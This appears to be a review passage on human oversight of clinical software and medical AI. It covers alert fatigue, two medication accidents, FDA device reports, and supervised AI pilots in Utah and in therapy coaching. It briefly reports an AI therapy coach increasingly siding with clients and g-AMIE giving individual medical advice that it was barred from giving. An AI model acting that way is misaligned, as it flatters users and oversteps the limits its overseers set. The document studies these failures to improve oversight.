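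*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care measured what happened after hospitals started using them. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the software's alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but not that it saves lives.

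### Alerts that belong to nobody

When an alert reaches several people, diffusion of responsibility can leave it unanswered. Suppose a nurse who knows that an alert is theirs alone answers 90% of the time. The hospital then sends each alert to four people, who each answer only 40% of the time because they assume a colleague will. If their decisions are independent, the share of alerts that nobody answers rises from 10% to 13%, and two or more people duplicate work by answering about half of the alerts. If all four tend to be busy at the same time, even more alerts will go unanswered.

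Some alerts reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that asked clinicians to verify the drugs a patient was taking before admission, but also appeared when an outpatient clinician merely opened the record. Another interrupted physicians who entered the same verification process before the pharmacist had finished their part. These clinicians were right to dismiss the alerts, but they may also have learned to assume that alerts are usually meant for someone else.

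One remedy is to make one person responsible for each alert. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse reviews the software's output and escalates cases that need attention. Studies have linked this arrangement to faster antibiotic treatment. The paper also describes five emergency departments that introduced automated monitoring, nurse navigators and remote consultations. The share of patients with sepsis who received every required early treatment step rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. The departments introduced all three changes together, so it is unclear how much the nurses contributed.

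To find alerts that several people saw and nobody answered, a hospital would have to log who received each alert, when each person opened it and who treated the patient. The published TREWS figures show only whether someone entered an evaluation. Nobody entered one for about 3,500 alerts (11%). In some of these cases, several people may have read the alert and each left it to the others. In other cases, a clinician may have treated the patient without entering an evaluation.

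### Unaided skill after regular use

Researchers can learn little about deskilling from alert logs, because the system is normally running when clinicians make their decisions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by looking only at colonoscopies performed without AI in Poland, before and after clinics began to use AI routinely. Sánchez reports that endoscopists found adenomas (precancerous polyps) in 28.4% of these unaided examinations before the change and 22.4% after it, a relative drop of about a fifth.

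The two groups contained different patients, so their risk of adenomas may have differed. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients. If the endoscopists' skill stayed the same, the share of high-risk patients would have to fall from 42% to 12% to produce the whole drop. A change that large seems unlikely without an obvious reason, but a smaller change could account for part of the drop.

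A heavier workload is harder to rule out. If the clinics became busier, endoscopists may have had less time to inspect the bowel, and detection could have fallen even if AI had no effect on their skill. A comparison with similar clinics that hadn't adopted AI would help, because national changes in patients or workload would affect both groups. Before-and-after studies often don't account for even simple changes over time. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies it reviewed allowed for the time of year.

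If AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but grown used to waiting for the software to mark polyps, and so searched less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas lost skill would probably take longer to recover. Retesting the same endoscopists after a month without the software would help to distinguish the two explanations.

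The finding still needs replication. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and cites only this study as evidence of a loss of unaided skill. Sánchez selected sources rather than collecting every study, so the review may omit a replication.

A loss of this size wouldn't necessarily leave patients worse off overall. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Given those gains and the 6-point loss in Poland, a very rough estimate is that a clinic would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than 30% to 40% of examinations. This assumes that endoscopists who have lost some unaided skill still do as well with AI as those in the trials.

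Deskilling could also make AI look better in trials than it is. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28% of patients before their clinic adopts AI. After a year of regular use, they find them in 30% with AI and 22% without it. A trial that began then would show a gain of 8 points from AI, even though the detection rate is only 2 points higher than before the clinic adopted it. Researchers can avoid this by also measuring unaided performance before anyone starts using the system.

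### Review effort over months of use

When software drafts notes or replies, the record system can log how long a clinician keeps a draft open and how much of it they change. A fall in either could indicate complacency. Alert logs are only indirect evidence of how carefully clinicians review drafts, because accepting an alert is different from reading a draft closely enough to find a mistake. Few published studies seem to have measured how clinicians' review of drafts changes over months of use.

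Logs can prove that some reviews were inadequate. A 300-word draft takes 72 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so a clinician who signs it after 10 seconds can't have read all of it carefully. A longer time is only weak evidence of a careful review, because the clinician may have left the draft open while answering the phone.

A decline in editing is even harder to interpret. Suppose that when a hospital introduces the software, 10% of drafts contain an error and clinicians correct 9% of all drafts. A year later, an update has reduced errors to 5% of drafts, and clinicians correct 4%. The share of errors they catch has fallen from 90% to 80%, but an error still reaches the final record in 1% of drafts. An editing log would show only the drop from 9% to 4%, which could mean growing complacency, better software or both.

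To tell these apart, the hospital would need to check a random sample of drafts for errors, both as the software wrote them and as clinicians signed them. It would need to do this soon after introducing the software and again months later. If only 1% of signed drafts still contain errors, it would need several thousand drafts each time to detect a moderate decline.

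## Investigated accidents and incident reports

Logs record what clinicians clicked but rarely why. After an accident, investigators can ask the clinicians for their reasons and trace one decision through every person and machine that handled it. This is especially useful for studying drug orders, which usually pass several checks in a row, because most experiments pair one clinician with one system. The software in the two best-documented accidents followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

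### The antibiotic overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day, but that evening in the hospital a nurse gave him 38½. He later felt anxious, mildly confused and "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived after about an extra week in intensive care. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the people involved for a book and recounts the case in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

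The error began when a pharmacist asked the resident physician to correct her original order to a dose of 160 mg, as Salber (2015) explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*. The ordering screen accepted doses in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram of body weight and defaulted to the last unit used, which was milligrams per kilogram. The resident typed 160, meaning one tablet, and the software recorded 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed. Each tablet counted as 160 mg, so the number of tablets equalled his weight in kilograms, which must have been about 38.5.

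The resident ignored an alert. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site. The pharmacist also dismissed an alert, while working in a cramped room with three others as alerts kept appearing for other drugs. A $7 million robot then picked the tablets for the order. Wachter says a technician used to pour them from a jar by hand, and would probably have stopped halfway to ask the pharmacist what was going on.

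The nurse found the dose strange, The World (2016) reports. She was working on an unfamiliar ward and considered asking the head nurse, but decided not to because that nurse was busy. She knew a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order, and she expected the barcode scan to confirm whether it was right. When she scanned the first tablet, the system showed that 38 more were needed. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. His mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had little reason to object.

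| Step | What it checked | What the person relied on, or the design took for granted | What would have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident enters the dose | The number 160 | The unit was milligrams | The dose displayed as a number of tablets |
| Resident sees an alert | Probably nothing, since she ignored it | Alerts rarely matter | A message that the dose was 39 times the usual one |
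| Pharmacist reviews the order | Too little to notice the unit | The resident had made the correction | The new dose displayed beside the 160 mg requested |
| Robot picks the tablets | Drug and quantity against the order | Two people had approved the dose | A maximum number of tablets per dose |
| Nurse scans the barcode | Drug and quantity against the order | Two people had approved the dose | The boy's dose at home |
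| Nurse gives the tablets | Whether the dose seemed plausible | The doctor, pharmacist and scanner had ruled out a mistake | A call to the pharmacist |

Wachter doesn't report everyone's reasoning, so some entries in the third column are inferences from what people did.

After the resident typed the order, it went through five checks: an alert to the doctor, an alert to the pharmacist, the robot, the scanner and the nurse. The error rates that follow are invented for illustration. If each check independently missed 10% of wrong doses, 1 wrong dose in 100,000 would reach a patient. But the robot and the scanner compared the tablets with the order, so they would miss every error in the order itself. The other three checks would let through 1 in 1,000 of those errors. If the doctor and the pharmacist also dismissed 90% of alerts unread, and caught 90% of the errors in the rest, about 1 in 12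 would reach a patient. A hospital could therefore have five checks and still depend almost entirely on the nurse to catch an error in the order.

### The death at Vanderbilt

Many hospitals keep drugs on the ward in automated dispensing cabinets, which normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has approved the order. In an emergency, a nurse can use the cabinet's override function to take a drug without waiting for that approval.

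On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was due to have a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, where she was recovering from bleeding in the brain. She was claustrophobic and asked for something for anxiety. A doctor ordered Versed, a brand name for the sedative midazolam. Federal inspectors later reconstructed the times in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018). The order entered the system at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist verified it at 2:49. At 2:59, a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, used an override to take vecuronium from a cabinet instead. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing, but leaves the patient conscious. Staff called the emergency team at 3:29, and Murphey later died.

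The scanning staff had asked the neurological intensive care unit for a nurse because their own nurses couldn't monitor a sedated patient. Vaught, who was helping wherever the unit needed her that day, was training a new nurse and heading to the emergency department to do a swallowing test. She looked in the cabinet for Versed under Murphey's name and didn't find it.

Accounts differ on why Vaught's search failed. According to a 2022 University of Florida case summary, the order did not appear, and the hospital's medication safety officer testified about technical problems with the cabinets. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* cites court documents stating that Vaught typed "VE" when she should have searched for midazolam, the generic name. Both accounts could be true. The pharmacist had verified the order ten minutes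 earlier, so a search for midazolam might have worked unless a fault had kept the order off Murphey's list.

Vaught then used the override, which opened a much larger list of drugs, and typed "VE" again. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* says she was talking to the trainee about the swallowing test as she typed. She took the first drug on the list, vecuronium. She read the back of the vial to find out how much liquid to add, but by her own account did not recheck the name.

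### The checks that were missing

The pharmacist had checked the drug that was ordered, but Vaught took out vecuronium instead. Nobody had ordered vecuronium, so no pharmacist had a reason to review it. The override therefore bypassed the only point at which the cabinet would have matched the drug she took out to the order.

A barcode scan at the bedside would have checked the vial against the order, but the radiology department in Nashville did not yet have scanners. The scan would probably have revealed the mistake, because the order was right and the vial didn't match it. The same type of check falsely reassured the nurse in San Francisco because the tablets matched an order that was wrong.

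Watching Murphey after the injection was the last chance to catch the error. Vaught left for the emergency department after giving it, though Patient Safety Solutions notes that the inspection report doesn't say how long she stayed first. Someone who saw Murphey stop breathing might have saved her with a ventilator. The hospital's policy listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but gave no guidance on how or how often to monitor patients given such drugs.

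Overriding a cabinet without an emergency was not unusual in American hospitals. The inspectors quoted a vice president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, who said in 2018 that staff sometimes did so without an order, or because they expected one. Vaught maintained that technical problems and flawed procedures at Vanderbilt made her error possible. If faults often hid valid orders, nurses would have needed the override for routine drugs, and a step meant for emergencies would have come to feel ordinary. How often Vanderbilt nurses used the override this way matters in judging her, because an action that colleagues take every day is weak evidence of unusual recklessness.

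### The inspection and the prosecution

Federal inspectors arrived unannounced on 31 October 2018, ten months after the death, to investigate a complaint. They declared "immediate jeopardy", a serious and immediate threat to patients, and found that nurses had not followed medication policies. They also faulted the hospital for not analysing all the causes in its own review and not adding enough safeguards around overrides of paralysing and other high-alert drugs.

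The hospital had already removed vecuronium from the override list on 1 March 2018. It left another paralysing drug, rocuronium, on the list because it judged that delaying access would put patients at greater risk. After the inspection, it put the words "PARALYZING AGENT" before the name of every such drug and changed the override search so that nurses had to type "PARA" to find one, and typing "VE" would no longer bring one up. This is probably a better safeguard than another warning, because it works even when the nurse is talking to someone else. The hospital also rewrote its policies to specify monitoring of patients during and after transport and after they receive high-alert drugs.

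Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, and a spokesman for the district attorney said the override was central to the charge. At the trial, an investigator testified that the hospital bore a "heavy" responsibility. Patient Safety Solutions reports that in March 2022 the jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* (Taylor, 2023) reports that she lost her nursing licence and received three years' probation.

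ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* argues that the prosecution ignored the hospital's failures and that the defence didn't fully explain them to the jury. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, points out that the cabinet offered vecuronium, a paralysing drug, after a nurse had typed just two letters, and couldn't search brand and generic names together. The hospital also stored vecuronium outside a sealed emergency kit and let doctors order Versed by its brand name, which the manufacturer had discontinued in 2003.

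UCSF fired nobody over the antibiotic overdose. Its patient lived and Vaught's died, but that alone doesn't explain why the two nurses were treated differently. The San Francisco nurse used the check she had, and it misled her, whereas Vaught didn't read the drug's name on the vial in her hand. But both nurses worked with systems that made the mistake easy, and punishing either of them would not have changed those systems.

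### Reports on AI devices

The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries involving medical devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 AI devices and found 489 reported events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and 1 death. These reports concerned only 36 of the devices. The other 655 had none, so some problems probably went unreported.

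*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) analysed malfunction reports and found that many of those coded as algorithm malfunctions were errors by technicians or analysts. Counting the codes therefore overstates the algorithm's share of the problems and understates the share that arises in use. The database doesn't track how often technicians and analysts make these errors, or how the errors relate to the device's design. The counts also don't show which kind of problem harmed more patients.

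Some errors in how clinicians use software would never reach the database. The same analysis gives the example of software that reports diabetes risk as log odds, a statistical scale that few clinicians can interpret. A log odds of 0.5 means a 62% risk, but a busy doctor could easily read it as 50%. If the doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, there is no malfunction to report, because the software worked as intended.

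Manufacturers reported potential health risks for only 42 of the 691 devices. They mentioned user errors for 30 devices and algorithmic errors for 29.

### Checks that match without making sense

The robot and the scanner in San Francisco checked only that the tablets matched the order, not whether the order made sense for a boy of that size. Matching is useful, as the Vanderbilt case shows, but a clinician can easily mistake a match for evidence that the order itself is right.

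A third case, described by PSNet, shows a more basic gap in supervision. A nurse misread a correct order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The right dose needed 4 vials, but the nurse took 32 from three dispensing machines and needed two infusion bags and an extra line to give them. The patient died within minutes. A later audit of the pharmacy system added up the vials. If the system had counted them as the nurse took them, it could have stopped the nurse from taking a fifth.

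Checking whether an order makes sense requires information about the patient. Penda's AI Consult, which reviews the whole record, is closer to this kind of check than a barcode scanner is. But a simple non-AI rule comparing the dose with the patient's previous one would have caught the Septra order.

### Alerts that look like every other alert

Clinicians received relevant warnings in these cases, but the warnings didn't stand out. The cabinet at Vanderbilt displayed a warning in a red box that overrides were for urgent orders. The warning, as described in the hospital's timeline, did not include the fact that the drug would stop the patient's breathing.

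*10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), from the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a similar failure at a rehabilitation centre. A patient's order for the heart drug digoxin was for 625 micrograms instead of about 62. The pharmacist got a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum, but overrode it without calling the doctor, even though the hospital's policy required the call. A nurse then gave the tenfold dose.

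PSNet's primer recommends ranking alerts by severity and letting only the severe ones interrupt clinicians. That would help if it made the alert for a 39-fold overdose look different from one for a trivial rounding problem. An alert could also state the size of the discrepancy, which takes only a second to read. Blocking extreme doses would be safer still for most patients. Some patients need unusual doses, though, so the hospital would have to give their doctors a quick way to order them.

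### Earlier approval as evidence

The nurse in San Francisco took the doctor's and pharmacist's approval as evidence that the dose was right. That was reasonable in principle, but the strength of the evidence depended on how carefully they had checked. Suppose half of all orders as odd as this one are mistakes. If the doctor and pharmacist would each independently stop 90% of the mistakes, an order they have both approved has a 1% chance of being wrong. If they each dismiss nine alerts in ten unread, and so stop only 9% of the mistakes, the chance is 45%. The scan shouldn't change either figure, because the tablets match the order whether or not the order is right.

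The nurse could not tell which of these situations she was in. Nothing in Wachter's account suggests she could see that two people had dismissed overdose alerts for this order. The earlier checks gave her a reason not to call the pharmacist, but they would have given her a reason to call if the scanner had displayed those dismissals along with the tablet count.

The nurse did stop and think, so this differs from diffusion of responsibility. She reached the wrong conclusion because she overestimated how independent and thorough each approval was.

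### Hindsight and missing reports

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects the people involved as well as investigators. When Wachter asked the nurse what she had been thinking, she said that the boy was a good kid to take so many pills, and then began to cry. Wachter comments that in retrospect she knew it was crazy. At the time, the order seemed strange, but the hospital treats children with rare diseases, and some strange orders there are correct.

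An investigator who starts with the seizure and works backwards will find a missed opportunity at every step. Reviewers could judge the decisions more fairly by examining them without knowing the outcome, mixed with similar decisions that ended well. At Vanderbilt, they would compare Vaught's override with other overrides from the same cabinet that month. If most of those nurses also searched by two letters and ignored the red box, reviewers would learn little about Vaught from the override itself, though her failure to read the vial might still be unusual.

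Many accidents are never investigated because nobody reports them. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives several reasons: staff may not realise that a device contributed to the harm, may not know how to report it, or may work where such reports are not usually made. Even the Vanderbilt error was easy to miss, because the patient's chart had no entry for vecuronium. Staff discovered it that afternoon because another nurse found the vial and asked Vaught whether this was the drug she had given. Without the vial, they might have attributed the harm to the patient's brain injury.

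Reported errors are probably the more dramatic ones. A 39-fold overdose caused a seizure within hours, but a dose 50% too high might have had no effect that anyone would have linked to the order. Among errors involving AI, omission errors are probably the least likely to be reported.

Even if every incident were reported, calculating a rate would require knowing how often people used the device. If one device generates 50 reports from a million scans and another generates 5 from 10,000, the first has ten times as many reports but a tenth of the rate. A hospital that encourages its staff to report problems will also look worse than one that doesn't. PSNet cites a newspaper investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not responding properly to patient-monitor alarms. That figure is reason enough to act, but it doesn't include the patients the same alarms saved.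 Wachter himself believes that computers have made care safer overall.

A hospital can estimate the missing rate by testing its own checks. It could create fictitious patients, enter 100 orders with the wrong dose unit, and record which step stops each one, with someone ready to intercept any tablets that reach the ward. If the doctor and pharmacist stop 30 and the nurses stop 60 of the remaining 70, the nurses are catching most of the errors, and 10 of the 100 wrong doses would have reached a patient.

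## Pilots in which the system acts and a clinician supervises

In the accidents above, clinicians made or approved each decision before it affected the patient. Some newer systems interview patients, set doses or renew prescriptions themselves, and a clinician reviews the case later or not at all. The table covers four of them: g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients but leaves medical advice to a physician; UpDoc, which gives instructions about insulin; a pilot in Utah that renews prescriptions; and an AI coach that people in therapy use between sessions.

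| System | What it may do alone | What brings in a clinician | How long the clinician has | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | Interview the patient and draft a plan | Every case | No fixed limit, but the patient waits | Transcript, medical note and draft message |
| UpDoc | Tell patients what dose to take, within limits | The patient, if the system tells them to seek help | None before a dose within the limits | Targets and limits, chosen in advance |
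| Utah renewals, after the first 250 patients | Renew an existing prescription | Doubts raised by the software, the patient or the pharmacist | None before a routine renewal | Information the AI gathered |
| AI coach | Talk with the client | A second model's safety alert | The conversation stays paused until the therapist restores access | The alert and the conversation |

The physician overseeing g-AMIE is in the loop, because no diagnosis should reach the patient without approval. In the other three arrangements, clinicians are on the loop for most cases. The g-AMIE results come from a simulation, and the Utah and AI coach results come largely from the companies' own staff.

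### Reviewing an interview after it ends

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which g-AMIE used text chat to interview actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. The system was not allowed to give individual medical advice, so a second AI agent screened each reply before the patient saw it. A physician could then edit the note and the draft message, and either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

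The actors repeated each scenario with two comparison groups, one of early-career primary care physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups followed the same rules as g-AMIE. Experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, and other physicians rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
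|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first, according to an AI rater | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Draft messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The gaps probably exaggerate g-AMIE's advantage. Clinicians rarely interview patients by text while withholding their opinion, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study likely underestimates what clinicians can do. The patients were also simulated, as in the earlier AMIE consultations.

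The reviewing physicians thought about 40% of the sections they read needed edits that probably mattered clinically. Yet their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13, an imbalance that chance alone would produce about one time in 20. This modestly supports the claim that human review lowers the accuracy of a better system. But physicians often added advice to escalate care, which could prevent serious harm without improving the diagnosis. The independent raters approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios.

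Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a physician could review five cases an hour instead of seeing three patients. Because the two times come from different studies, the true difference could be larger or smaller.

A physician who reads the transcript can't see the answers to questions that g-AMIE didn't ask. Although g-AMIE covered more of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important than either comparison group did, it covered only 64.2% of them. In 6 of the 60 interviews, it also gave individual medical advice that no physician had checked.

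### Setting limits before the system acts

According to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion piece in Hindustan Times, the FDA cleared UpDoc in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians do much of the supervising in advance by setting targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or direct patients to seek help.

Suppose a clinician sets a maximum of 40 units of insulin a day. If a software fault produces a dose of 400 units, the limit blocks it. But the limit would allow a patient's usual 36 units even when a stomach bug has left them barely eating and that dose could be dangerous. Limits would have stopped the 39-fold antibiotic overdose in San Francisco, but they offer much less protection against an ordinary dose that is wrong for that day. To catch that kind of error, the system has to ask the right questions,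 such as whether the patient is eating normally.

Neither UpDoc's clearance nor the insulin trial cited in the JAMA essay shows how often the limits set by a clinician prevent a harmful dose in routine use.

### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions in a 12-month pilot. The state waived the legal requirements that stood in the way, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It excludes controlled substances and injectable drugs, and the AI can't start a new drug or change a dose.

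The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The software checks the prescription against a national dispensing record, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the case looks routine, and refers the patient to a physician if the case looks complex or the information conflicts. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer the case to a physician.

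The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of review. Physicians check every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. In this last stage, a patient who gets a 30-day supply just after one monthly review may finish it before the next one.

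The first stage is too small to rule out rare errors. If 0.5% of renewals contained a serious error, there would be a 29% chance that 250 renewals contained none. After 1,250 renewals, that chance would be below 1%.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. At those rates, for every 1,000 renewal requests, the AI would propose renewing 720 and refer the other 280 to a physician. Physicians would agree with about 655 of the proposed renewals and want more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They would consider about 87 of the referrals too cautious.

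When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This figure could not have been lower than the first physician's 91%, because the second review could only add approvals. Two physicians who each approved 91% of renewals at random would reach 99% by the same measure. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

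The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, so a physician checked every renewal in these results. The results are useful evidence of how often the AI's proposals look reasonable, but they don't show how safe the pilot will be once renewals go out unchecked.

The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss the same facts the AI missed. Suppose a specialist told a patient last week to stop taking a drug, but the dispensing record still lists the prescription as active. If the patient doesn't mention the visit, the AI and the physician will probably both approve the renewal, and their agreement would count as a success.

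The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the dispensing record lacks recent test results, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses. It recommends encouraging patients to share their full health records or have a free video appointment, but not requiring either. It argues that clinicians and pharmacists already renew many prescriptions with limited information, and that a strict requirement would exclude some of the patients who most need the service.

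The memorandum also argues that full records would add little, because the pilot already excludes the drugs for which they matter most. Yet it proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list of permitted drugs and requiring recent laboratory results for some blood thinners and a diuretic. These proposals suggest that the original list was less conservative than the memorandum assumes.

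The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a reasonable answer in April, but a physician will no longer review every decision once the pilot reaches its second stage.

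Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into its Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in the cases where its AI and physicians disagreed. The state said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Utah has since approved more pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 weekly, and then checks at least 10% each month. The licensing board chose the physician who oversees these reviews, which makes them more independent than Doctronic's. FOX 13's *Utah launches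 health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has also announced a network of outside evaluators.

### AI coaching between therapy sessions

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers its clients an AI coach. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitored about 350,000 conversations over ten months. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

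The company's monitoring has three layers:

- **Design.** Psychologists wrote instructions that forbid the coach to diagnose, recommend drugs or handle a crisis. The company tests each new version on simulated clients, including one who gradually reveals that they are taking extra doses of a prescribed drug.
- **Live monitoring.** A separate language model reads every message. If it detects a serious risk, such as active suicidal thoughts, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the therapist.
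- **Later review.** Another language model scores every conversation, and clinicians read some of them. They give priority to safety alerts, read a larger share of low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of those without flags.

The pause means the therapist doesn't have to react within seconds. But the client may not talk to anyone that night unless they call the crisis line.

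Human reviewers found problems that the automated layers had missed or caused. The live monitor was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the monitor's threshold. The coach also tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people, and did so more as a conversation went on, so the company limited how much of the earlier conversation the coach could see. Scult and colleagues report that both changes helped, but give no figures.

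They argue that clinicians can't review every output at this scale. At five minutes each, reviewing 350,000 conversations would take about 29,000 hours, the work of roughly 20 full-time clinicians over the ten months. That would be expensive but possible for a company with a network of more than 25,000 clinicians. They make a stronger argument about attention, citing research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. Approving each reply before it went out would also make the coach far less useful at night.

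The paper doesn't report an absolute error rate. It says that reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations that the automated scorer had flagged as in those it hadn't. How much of the problem this captures depends on how many conversations the scorer flags:

| Share of conversations flagged | Share of all poor conversations that are flagged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
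| 50% | 80% |

These shares follow from the four-to-one ratio and don't depend on the overall rate of poor conversations. If the scorer flags only 5% of conversations, most of the poor ones will be among the other 95%.

### What a filter lets through

Selective review concentrates a clinician's attention on the cases most likely to contain errors, but it depends on the filter that chooses them. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a month and makes 50 serious errors. A filter sends 500 cases (5%) to a clinician, including 40 of the 50 errors (80%). The clinician recognises and stops 36 of those 40 (90%). Of the 14 errors that get through, the clinician reviews 4 without recognising them, and nobody reviews the other 10.

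At five minutes a case, the filter cuts the clinician's reviewing time from 833 hours a month to 42. About 1 in 12 of the reviewed cases contains a serious error, compared with 1 in 200 of all cases. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would stop more errors only if the clinician could still recognise more than 72% of them after reading so many cases that are fine.

But even a perfect clinician would stop only 40 of the 50 errors. The example also assumes a very good filter, since errors are about 76 times as common in flagged cases as in the rest. The ratio in the coaching study was only four to one, although that study measured poor quality in general rather than serious errors.

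A filter is least useful when it misses the same cases as the system it checks. In Utah, the AI that proposes renewals also decides which cases need a physician, so once routine review ends, renewals it confidently gets wrong will reach the pharmacy without a physician seeing them. Grow Therapy uses a separate model as its filter, which is probably better. But language models often make the same mistakes, so the same remark may mislead both the coach and the filter.

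Developers also get uneven feedback about their filters. Physicians see every case that Doctronic's AI refers to them, so they will notice when it is too cautious. Once the pilot reaches its final stage, they will see only 5% to 10% of the renewals, so they will see only a fraction of the cases the AI should have referred but didn't. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more medications. If the company relied mainly on complaints about caution, the filter could become steadily more lenient while physicians never saw most of the cases it should have referred.

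### What a random audit adds

In a random audit, a clinician reads some of the cases that the filter did not flag. In the example, 9,500 unflagged cases contain 10 serious errors. If the clinician audits 5% of them (475 cases) and again recognises 90% of the errors in the cases they read, there is a 63% chance that they will find no serious errors in a given month. On average, they find about one every two months, usually too late to help that patient.

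The main value of an audit is that it gives the hospital a rough estimate of how many errors the filter misses, which it would not otherwise have. After a year, the clinician will have read 5,700 unflagged cases. Finding five errors among them would suggest that the filter misses about eight recognisable errors each month, though the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 19.

An audit can also reveal that the filter has deteriorated. Suppose an update halves the share of errors the filter catches, from 80% to 40%. The clinician then stops 18 errors a month instead of 36, and 32 pass instead of 14. Anyone who looks only at the flagged cases will see fewer errors and conclude that the system has become safer. The audit, however, would find an average of 1.4 errors a month instead of 0.5. A single month's result could be chance, but several months of higher counts would be a good reason to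 investigate.

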